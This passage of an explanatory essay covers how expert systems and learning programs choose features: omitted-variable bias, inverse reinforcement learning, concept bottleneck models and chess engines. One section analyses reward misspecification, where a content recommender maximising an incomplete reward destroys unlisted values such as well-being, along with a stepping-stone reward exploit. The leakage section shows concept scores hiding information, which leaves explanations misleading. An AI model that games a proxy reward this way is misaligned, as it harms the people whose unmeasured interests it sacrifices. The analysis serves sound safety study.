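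The interviews also depend on a skilled interviewer. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* describes the knowledge of how to conduct them as largely implicit, and analyzes an expert interviewer's transcripts to work out what the interviewer was doing. Writing instructions for a language model to conduct the interviews is difficult for the same reason. The features and rules it elicits also need to be tested, as a human interviewer's do, on whether they reproduce the experts' decisions on new cases.

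A designer can show experts a working model and ask what is wrong with it, instead of asking for a full explanation. This suits people who find it easier to recognise a mistake than to state a rule. It worked with the labour-ward nurses, and the soybean expert Barry Jacobsen improved his rules after a program outperformed them.

Experts can also write the first draft of the rules together. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems* describes 18 family doctors who spent a weekend recording how they diagnose four routine but not trivial conditions. They concluded that they could agree on draft sets of rules once they focused on rules explicit enough to program. The paper calls this an early and ad hoc experiment. Doctors can also agree on a rule that none of them follows, so the next step would be to run the draft on real cases and show the doctors where it differs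 from their own decisions.

Experts who check a working model may accept a plausible answer that they wouldn't have chosen themselves, and they can't correct a mistake that no test case reveals. A designer can reduce both problems by asking for the expert's decision before showing the model's, and by including rare cases among the test cases.

### More prompting or more experts?

Researchers have proposed many ways to question experts but have seldom compared them. Nicholson (1992), in *Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems*, noted that few studies had predicted which methods would work best and then tested those predictions.

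*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) compares surgeons' descriptions of an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck, with and without structured prompting. The surgeons described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it, still leaving out about a third. Three of them had taught the operation on video before the structured interview, so some of their improvement may have come from going over it a second time.

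Asking more experts can fill some of these gaps, but how many depends on whether they all forget the same things. Suppose each expert names 44% of the steps. If their omissions are unrelated, $n$ experts together should name a share of $1 - 0.56^n$. Now suppose instead that a quarter of the steps are so automatic that no expert ever mentions them, and that omissions among the rest are unrelated:

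| Number of experts | Steps named if omissions are unrelated | Steps named if everyone omits the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 69% | 62% |
| 3 | 82% | 70% |
| 6 | 97% | 75% |

These figures are illustrative, but they show why a designer should look at what each new expert adds. If the third expert adds almost nothing, the list may be complete, or all three may be leaving out the same steps. A trainee who still has to think about every step might then be more useful than a fourth expert.

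## What goes wrong when a needed feature is missing?

Leaving a needed feature off the list makes a program less accurate and can distort the weights of the remaining features. Statisticians call this distortion omitted-variable bias.

In an invented example, a doctor is more willing to prescribe a drug when the illness is severe and less willing when the patient has kidney damage. The designer lists severity but not kidney damage. Call severity $x$ and kidney damage $z$, both measured in standard deviations from the average:

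$$\text{willingness} = w_1x + w_2z \qquad\qquad z = s\,x + \text{noise}$$

The slope $s$ is how much kidney damage rises, on average, with each unit of severity. A regression that has only $x$ gives it the weight of severity itself plus the effect of the kidney damage that tends to come with it. With $w_1 = 1$, $w_2 = -2$ and $s = 0.8$:

$$\text{learned weight} = w_1 + w_2s = 1 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.6$$

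The doctor counts severity in favour of the drug, but the program counts it against.

More records from the same clinic only make the estimate of −0.6 more precise. Testing the program on new patients there won't expose the problem either, because −0.6 is the best weight for anyone who knows only how severe the illness is. The program fails when severity and kidney damage come apart. Suppose it moves to a second clinic, where the two are unrelated but the doctors decide in the same way:

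| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of kidney damage on severity | 0.8 | 0 |
| Best weight for severity alone | −0.6 | 1 |
| Correlation of the program's predictions with the doctors' willingness | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The program now tends to recommend the drug for the wrong patients. If the slope had been zero at the first clinic too, the program would have learned the correct weight of 1, and leaving out kidney damage would only have made its predictions less accurate.

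Omitted-variable bias can also make experts look worse at explaining themselves than they are. If the doctor said that severity counts in favour of the drug, a researcher who estimated a weight of −0.6 from her records would think she was mistaken. The cholesterol study avoided this with its randomly generated patients, but studies of real records can't. When a learned weight has the opposite sign from the one experts give, a designer should look for a missing feature before deciding the experts are wrong.

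### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The same problem affects programs that learn a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) used driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They could list what a driver cares about, such as keeping a safe distance, staying away from pedestrians and not changing lanes too often. But they didn't think they could confidently write down how to trade off these concerns, even though they could drive competently.

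They assumed that the reward at each moment is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, with unknown weights $w$. If $\mu$ is the total of each feature that a way of driving collects over time, with later moments counting slightly less, then its total reward is $w \cdot \mu$. The program looks for weights that could explain the expert's driving:

1. It starts with any way of driving and works out its feature totals.
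2. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every way of driving found so far by the largest margin.
3. It works out the best way to drive under those weights and adds it to the collection.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no weights give the expert more than a tiny margin.

A mixture of the collected ways of driving then has almost the same feature totals as the expert, so it earns almost the same reward, whatever the expert's weights are. The program doesn't need to find the true weights, which is useful if experts can't state them.

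But this guarantee covers only the listed features. A car could match the expert's speed and following distance and still pass much closer to pedestrians if nobody had listed them. Abbeel and Ng note that the resulting loss is limited by the size of the missing part of the reward. If that part is never larger than $e$ at any moment, and each moment counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the loss it adds is at most:

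$$\frac{2e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the experiments, the highest possible total reward is 100. An $e$ of 0.01 adds a loss of at most 2, which a designer might accept. An $e$ of 0.5 raises that limit to 100, so the guarantee is worth very little. Forgetting a slight preference for the middle lane is therefore fairly harmless, but forgetting pedestrians could cause a large loss.

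Listing every conceivable feature also has a drawback. In Abbeel and Ng's analysis, doubling the number of features slightly more than doubles the number of demonstrations sufficient to guarantee a given accuracy.

### Maximising an incomplete reward

The damage can be much worse when a program pushes the listed features as high as it can instead of matching an expert's totals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed this with a mathematical model. It assumes that:

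- people value several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another;
- the robot's reward mentions only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of those rises;
- the robot keeps raising its reward as far as possible, and nobody changes the reward along the way.

Their example is a program that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, a cap that represents limited space and attention. The designers can name all four attributes, but they put only revenue and quality in the reward because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

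The table follows one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration:

| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Program's reward | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the program does what its designers want. Revenue and quality start low, so raising them is worth the small loss of diversity and well-being. After the second row, the designers lose more than they gain. In the last step, the program gives up the remaining diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points of reward. A designer who checked only the reward would see it improve at every step.

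In this example, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in other cases there is no limit to how bad things can get. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Choose any level of total value, however low, and consider every possible state of the world that is at least that good.
2. Among these states, find the one that gives the robot the highest reward. Such a state exists if pushing the world far enough in any direction always makes it either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
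3. From that state, take some of an unmentioned attribute away and spend the freed resources on a mentioned one. The robot's reward goes up.
4. The new state must be worse than the chosen level, because the state in step 2 had the highest reward of all those that were good enough.
5. A robot that keeps raising its reward will therefore end up below the chosen level, as long as the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

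This holds for any list that leaves something out, so choosing the attributes more carefully doesn't help if the list stays fixed. But the theorem doesn't specify how soon the harm occurs, and a program that stopped at the second row of the table would have done a lot of good. The theorem also depends on the attributes competing. If diverse content brought in more revenue, the program could raise revenue by preserving it.

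Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies. The first is a robot that leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any increase in its reward is then a real improvement, but the improvement may be small. In the example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 prevents any improvement in revenue and quality. It is also hard to make a robot preserve things that nobody has listed.

The second remedy is for people to keep updating the reward. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If it takes resources from attributes missing from the reward only when this improves the included ones, people can include the attributes where a little more effort would currently do the most good, and update the reward as those attributes change. In the example, they would need to step in at the second row. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for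 them to react.

The third remedy combines the other two. At each step, the robot may change only two attributes, trading the one where extra effort would do the most good against the one where it would do the least. In the example, it could first trade diversity for revenue until both are 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. Doing the same with well-being and quality would then raise it to 20, the best possible total. This method always reaches the best outcome in the model, but it requires people to know how much they care about every attribute in the current situation. It can help with features that people know about but didn't list, though not with ones that nobody has noticed.

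Even a complete list of features doesn't make maximising safe, because wrong weights can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for reaching a stepping stone on the way to the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes 1,000 steps each time, an average of 0.1 points a step. If the reward mistakenly gives 5 points for each step spent at the stepping stone, the highest-scoring policy is to stay there forever. Crude weights worked well in Dawes's predictions because nobody was searching for behaviour that exploited their errors.

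### Noticing that a feature is missing

People often show a robot what they want by moving its arm. If they care about something that isn't among the robot's features, the robot may wrongly attribute their movements to a feature it does have. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a way for a robot to detect when none of its features explains what a person did.

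The robot gives each possible route a cost, which is a weighted sum of its features, and assumes that people usually prefer cheap routes:

$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{-\beta \times \text{cost of this route}}}{\text{sum of } e^{-\beta \times \text{cost}} \text{ over all routes}}$$

The number $\beta$ describes how closely people's choices follow the costs. At zero, people choose at random, and at high values they almost always take the lowest-cost route. Earlier methods usually fixed $\beta$ in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it along with the weights.

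Suppose there are three possible routes. Under one set of weights, the route a person took has a cost of 1 and the other two have a cost of 3. The formula gives her choice a probability of 0.33 if $\beta$ is 0 and 0.79 if $\beta$ is 1, so the higher value fits better. If her route has a cost of 3 and the others have a cost of 1, her choice has a probability of only 0.06 when $\beta$ is 1, so $\beta = 0$ fits better. If the best-fitting $\beta$ is low for every set of weights, that is evidence that the robot is missing a feature.

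Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights, with high confidence in 10 of 12 demonstrations |
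| Keep the cup away from their body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | For some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from a typical single demonstration, right from all 12 together |

The third result is much like omitted-variable bias. From the new starting position, some routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so a listed feature could explain them. The robot was confident in the wrong explanation, and would have remained so until it saw routes that avoided the body or the laptop but not both.

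The last result shows that a feature can be included but defined wrongly. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole route, so the best score came from lowering the cup immediately and then sliding it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed natural to them but scored poorly on the robot's measure.

Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. Suppose someone pushes mostly sideways and the cup also drops a little. A much gentler downward push would have lowered it just as far, so the person probably wasn't trying to lower it.

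Twelve other people tried this version. When they corrected a feature that wasn't on the robot's list, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every push. There was no significant difference when they corrected a listed feature. The method therefore helps keep the robot from learning the wrong thing from a correction, but it doesn't teach the robot the missing feature.

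### Teaching a feature by showing it

When $\beta$ is low, the robot that Bobu and Tomlin describe asks a person for feature traces, in which the person guides its arm to teach it the missing feature. To teach "distance from the laptop", for example, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

The robot learns the feature from these traces in four steps:

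1. It pairs up the positions along each trace. The feature should be stronger at the earlier position in each pair.
2. It adds pairs that match the start of each trace with the starts of the others, and likewise the ends, because the feature should be about equally strong at each.
3. It trains a small neural network to give every position a value from 0 to 1 that fits these comparisons.
4. It adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain and uses it to update the weight.

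Comparing pairs gets a lot of training data from a little human effort, as in apprenticeship scheduling. The traces in the experiments with a real arm averaged 39 positions, and a trace of that length gives 741 pairs. Ten traces give about 7,500 comparisons.

In the experiments with the real arm, an expert user taught the missing feature in three tasks. The resulting rewards were closer to the true ones than those a neural network learned from full demonstrations. A demonstration has to convey both what matters and how much it matters, whereas a trace conveys only what matters.

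The researchers then asked 12 people who didn't know the method to teach three features: distance from the table, from the laptop and from a person. Because of the pandemic, participants used a cursor to drag a simulated arm instead of moving the real one. They practised on one feature and gave ten traces for each of the other two. The features they taught were far more accurate than random ones. They were not significantly less accurate than an expert's ($p = 0.096$), but a study with so few people could easily have missed a real difference. Rewards built on the participants' features were also more accurate than rewards learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

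This is encouraging for features that people can show more easily than they can define. But all 12 participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. The study therefore doesn't establish whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, which is when showing would help most. To give a trace, a person must at least be able to tell where the feature is strong and where it is weak, and some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract for that.

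### Using language to choose features

Recent methods also use what people say. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) started with a robot that had plenty of information but hadn't learned which parts mattered. The robot described each moment with 19 numbers, including the positions of its hand, a laptop and a person. A language model processed an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which numbers were relevant.

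During training, the robot changed each supposedly irrelevant number at random and added a penalty if its estimate of the reward changed. It learned to mostly ignore those numbers, but could still use one if the demonstrations strongly suggested that the language model was wrong. Deleting the numbers instead worked poorly when the language model made mistakes. A method that took in the instruction but didn't mark anything as irrelevant needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as the robot's method.

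The language model rarely missed anything relevant, but it often kept too much:

| Instruction | Relevant numbers that it kept | Kept numbers that were relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 79% |
| Ambiguous, such as "Stay away" | 91% | 53% |
| Ambiguous, after clarification by a language model | 88% | 71% |

A language model clarified the instructions by comparing the demonstration with the shortest route and suggesting what the person meant. This removed many irrelevant numbers but also lost slightly more of the relevant ones. The overall results still improved. The researchers generated these instructions from the true preferences, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone forgets to mention something they care about.

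A feature can also be on the list but get too little attention in the demonstrations. Someone focused on keeping a cup upright may pass the laptop at a different distance each time, and the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy with the cup. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for a feature that varies unusually widely between demonstrations, names it, and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account.

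Twelve people tried this with a real arm. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's behaviour, on a scale where 0 is the worst available and 1 is the best:

| Before the new demonstrations, the robot | Average change |
|---|---|
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The gain is small and depends on how the robot used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, the robot treated the new demonstrations as evidence mainly about that feature. Without this adjustment, the average change was −0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the same adjustment to all three groups, the differences were no longer significant. Naming the feature seems to help largely because the robot then has information about what the person was paying attention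 to.

People who only watched the robot often misidentified the feature it had got wrong, so seeing a mistake doesn't always reveal its cause. But the researchers made sure the robot always named the right feature, and they had told participants in advance about all four features that mattered. In simulations with extra, irrelevant objects, a language model first removed features it judged unimportant, with instructions to remove any it was unsure about. A robot that worked this way might never ask about an unusual preference.

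*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method for editing the list of features itself. FLEX uses language to choose the features and demonstrations to set their weights, a division much like the one Gombolay and colleagues proposed for experts. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add distance from the laptop to the list, broaden it to distance from all electronics, or remove a feature that no longer seems relevant, such as distance from a bowl.

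The researchers compared FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features. In simple navigation tasks, ALGAE scored a perfect 1.00 when the only problem was a missing feature and 0.95 when it was an unnecessary one, but 0.59 when a feature was too narrow. For example, a robot that has learned to avoid a stove may still run into a kettle, even though its feature list seems to cover the danger. Across simulations and tests with people's own corrections, FLEX earned more reward than the methods it was compared with.

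Removing features is the riskiest of the three edits, because someone who complains about a laptop may still care about the bowl. The results for ALGAE suggest that keeping one unnecessary feature often does little harm, so a designer could require stronger evidence to remove a feature than to add one.

Adding a feature also requires the data to calculate it, as well as a good description. FLEX's language model writes code to calculate the new feature, and that code can use only information the robot already has. On the labour ward, a nurse's remark about heart monitors would not have helped the program until someone recorded which rooms had them.

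## When do learned features do better than named ones?

A designer who worries about missing features can let the program build its own from raw data instead of asking for a list. Chess is a good test of the two approaches because programmers spent decades turning what strong players know into features, and anyone can compare two programs by having them play each other.

### From chess books to a neural network

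A chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. The formula that gives the score is its evaluation function. In a simple hand-designed one, the score is a weighted sum. Here is an invented example in which White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together:

| Feature | White's advantage | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
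| Material | 6 − 9 = −3 | 1 | −3.0 |
| Available moves | +8 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Weak pawns around the enemy king | +1 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| **Total** | | | **−1.5** |

A positive total favours White, so this formula rates Black as better.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a huge number of hand-designed features. Its designers wanted to include every evaluation term from chess books, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on computer chips. They evidently expected the books to leave things out, since they also planned terms for every known weakness of computer players and left a way to add hardware if new weaknesses appeared. The machine had 480 chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, so its search could find many tactics that no feature described.

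The chess engine Stockfish also relied on a hand-written evaluation until 2020, when its developers added a neural network that scores positions from basic inputs, mainly where the pieces are. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the two evaluations, each guiding the same search. The version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63% with draws counted as half a win.

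Chess players express such results in Elo points. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent should score, on average:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A score of 63% corresponds to a lead of about 93 Elo points. In longer games on more processor threads, the lead was 89 points. Doggers reports in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the first full release with the network was about 130 points stronger than the previous version, though a release includes other improvements too.

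The gap later grew. *SF wiki exploration* quotes the engine's documentation, which rates the old hand-written evaluation about 250 points weaker, enough for the network to score 81% against it. That figure somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because the developers had stopped improving the hand-written version while they kept training new networks.

The Stockfish developers removed the old evaluation on 11 July 2023, the date stamped on *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), a build that includes the change. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives their explanation. The old code made up about a quarter of the engine, which by then used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that speed mattered more than accuracy. Removing it weakened the engine by about 2 Elo points. The developers had once hoped that the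 hand-written terms would suggest useful inputs for the network, but they hadn't.

In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user objected that the old evaluation had about a dozen factors that matched how a person thinks about chess. A player could turn these on or off, which isn't possible with the network.

### What the engine still owes to people

People still design some of Stockfish's inputs. In November 2025, the developers added features that record which pieces attack or defend which others. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes more than half a year of work and a discussion of over 11,000 messages. In one test, the change gained about 14 Elo points. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the developers later removed redundant attack features and added new ones for pairs of pawns.

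The new inputs reduce how much the network has to compute. In principle, it could have computed the attacks from the pieces' squares. But a chess engine has to evaluate positions very quickly, so its network must be small, and the squares alone are a poor starting point, as Quinlan found with chess endgames.

This looks like the division of labour that Gombolay and colleagues proposed, except that Stockfish's network also receives the position of every piece. If the developers overlook a useful relationship, the engine may play slightly worse, but the network can still learn that relationship from the positions. The program on the labour ward had no other source of information about the heart monitors.

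The chess books could still be right about which features matter, even though networks do well by learning their own. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human concepts had emerged inside its network during training. This is good evidence that players had named features that matter.

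Strong programs also seem to use features players haven't named. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may combine familiar concepts into something else, or store them in a form that is harder to detect.

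### Predicting the experts' features first

A chess engine can win without explaining its moves, but a radiologist may want to know whether a program saw a bone spur on an X-ray, and to correct it if it was wrong. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived a design that makes this possible. It has two parts:

$$\text{image } x \;\xrightarrow{\;g\;}\; \text{concept scores } \hat c \;\xrightarrow{\;f\;}\; \text{answer } \hat y$$

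A concept here is a feature that people name and the program learns to detect. The program's first part, $g$, is a neural network that estimates each concept, such as bone spurs or a narrowed joint. The second part, $f$, predicts the answer from those estimates alone. Experts have to label the concepts in the training images but not in new ones, and nobody has to write a formula for measuring a bone spur.

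Koh and colleagues tested three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the experts' concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from $g$'s estimates. In joint training, both parts learn together, so the program can adjust its concept scores to improve the final answer.

They used 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The knee error is roughly the typical distance from the radiologists' grade:

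| Training method | Error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Forcing the program to predict through the experts' concepts did not make its predictions worse on the X-rays. On the birds it lowered accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss.

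Radiologists use those same concepts to decide the grade, which helps explain the X-ray result. The program was predicting a summary of the features on its list. If it had been predicting patients' pain, limiting it to that list would probably have made it somewhat less accurate, since the knee-pain network used more than the features radiologists record. The bird test also favored the method. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, based on a majority vote, so the labels carried a lot of information about the species.

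To see how a correction works, suppose the second part uses this invented formula:

$$\text{grade} = 0.5 + 1.5 \times \text{bone spur} + 1 \times \text{narrowing}$$

The program scores an X-ray 0.9 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, so it predicts a grade of 2.05. A radiologist sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and sets that score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.7. She doesn't need to know anything about the network to make this correction.

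Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing some of the program's mistaken scores with the right ones, and accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network. The replacements came from the data set's labels, so corrections from a real radiologist, who sometimes disagrees with those labels, would probably raise accuracy less. Each correction would also affect only one X-ray. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* argues for editing the second part when a program relies on a misleading concept, which changes its predictions for every case.

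Training an ordinary network and reading the concepts from it afterwards does not give the same benefit. In the bird test, simple formulas applied to an ordinary network's internal numbers got 9.3% of the concepts wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. The network also doesn't use the formulas' results, so changing them would not change its answer.

### Incomplete lists and leaking scores

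Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness as any other list of features. If experts forget to include scales, a program may not be able to tell reptiles from other animals. The list is complete only if, once you know the concepts, the image tells you nothing more about the answer. Information theorists write this as:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$$

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are typically incomplete. Labelling every concept in every training image is expensive, and it is hard to know which concepts a future task will need.

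With an incomplete list, a program can get the right answer by hiding extra information in its concept scores, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the only concept is "has four legs", and the program has to tell dogs from lizards. Both have four legs, so the concept is useless for this. But joint training might settle on these scores:

| Animal | Score for "has four legs" | What a user sees | Program's answer |
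|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.90 | Four legs | Dog |
| Lizard | 0.98 | Four legs | Lizard |

The second part has learned that anything with a score above 0.95 for "four legs" is a lizard. Every answer and every concept is right, but the explanation is nonsense. If a user sees that a dog has four legs and correctly changes its score to 1, the program switches its answer from dog to lizard.

Researchers noticed the problem soon after Koh and colleagues' work. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) showed that a program can predict a concept accurately while relying on parts of the image that have little to do with it.

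*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy that a program gains over the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts:

$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the program} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\ 0)$$

If half of the animals are dogs and all of them have four legs, nobody can tell which are dogs with more than 50% accuracy from the number of legs alone. The program above scores 100%, so its leakage is 50 points. A leakage of zero is less informative, because a program that detects concepts poorly could leak information and still score below the limit.

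One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the second part. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. Rounding would stop the program above from using the difference between 0.90 and 0.98, but its accuracy would fall to 50% because a concept is missing, a problem the leak had hidden.

### Adding features without names

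Many researchers have responded by giving the program somewhere else to put the missing information. A side channel adds learned features, $\psi(x)$, which go straight from the image to the second part:

$$\hat y = f(\hat c,\ \psi(x))$$

In the animal example, $\psi(x)$ could record how scaly the skin is even if no one has named scales as a feature. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes several versions. Some add a few unnamed concepts, and others pass the whole image to the second part. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a similar design on data with a deliberately incomplete set of concepts.

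A side channel can undermine corrections. If a radiologist removes a false bone spur, the flaw in the image may still affect the answer through $\psi(x)$. Koh and colleagues pointed out this drawback in 2020 when explaining why their design has no such channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks training can largely solve this. The training sometimes sets all the program's concept scores to their true values and still requires the right answer. A program that stores information about scaliness in the score for legs would then fail, because the true value erases that information. The program has to keep the extra information where a correction won't erase it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this benign leakage and argues that realistic programs need some of it to be both accurate and correctable.

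This is a convincing answer to the problem of the dog that becomes a lizard, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know why the program gave its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when its list is incomplete. But with rounded scores and no side channel, a user can at least see everything the second part used, whereas a side channel lets it use information that has no name.

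The unnamed part could also be a confounder. For example, a side channel could carry information about which clinic took a knee X-ray to the second part of the model, without any concept that a radiologist could inspect or switch off. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general. That is true, but it doesn't help a hospital that chose a concept bottleneck to guard against them.

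### Letting a language model write the list

Experts' time is expensive, so some researchers have removed experts from the process. In a typical "label-free" model, a language model generates concepts for a task, and another model that handles both images and text scores how well each image fits them. Nobody has to list the concepts or label the training images.

Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks in their developers' own tests, which suggests that their lists are incomplete too. But those tests don't show whether experts would have written better lists. To find out, researchers would need to give the same program an expert's list and a language model's list of the same length and test both on the same cases. Encouragingly, the lists that Yu and colleagues generated automatically from medical articles matched doctors' lists.

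The method also needs concepts that someone can put into words, and a second model that can recognise them. This may work for birds, which appear in many captioned photographs, but it is harder for a specialised kind of scan.

Even a sensible-looking list of features may not explain the program's answers. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this by setting every concept to its correct value. Accuracy rose for three kinds of model trained on concept labels but fell sharply for a label-free model. Nobody had labelled that model's concepts, so the "correct" values were averages over training images with the same answer. The test therefore doesn't show exactly what a person's corrections would do. Still, a program that used its concepts as their names suggest should have done better with this help. A designer who asks a language model for features should check how the program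 uses them, as well as whether the names make sense.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a program has learned useful features that have no names, experts may be able to learn them from it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

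AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of numbers, $z$. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, $v$, so that $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. They found concepts as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
2. For each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with weaker ones. They looked for weights that gave the preferred continuation the higher (or, for things to avoid, the lower) value at every step, and kept as many weights as possible at zero.
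3. They used example positions to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, and kept the concept only if this helped with new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They removed another 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could reproduce them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description of any concept.

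| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four improved. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The counts for the 13 concepts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but even then, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

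It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think players this strong already look for unusual ideas. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle the question. The study also counted a puzzle as solved when the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, and it didn't test whether anyone played better afterwards.

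One puzzle shows why such concepts are hard to name. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better, but without that advance White would be lost.

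A weighted sum like the one in the table of material and weak pawns can't easily express this. To rate White as better here, the formula would have to count a weakened king for more than the three points of lost material, and it would then greatly overrate the same weakness in ordinary positions. Players know about weakened kings and about sacrifices, but the way the two fitted together here was new.

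Schut and colleagues describe the concept in words but warn that their description may not fully capture it. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. So people may be able to learn a machine's features from examples, as apprentices learn from an expert who can't explain her skill. This helps a player, but a designer who wants to put the feature on a checklist still needs an adequate description of it.

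### Data, stability and the need to check

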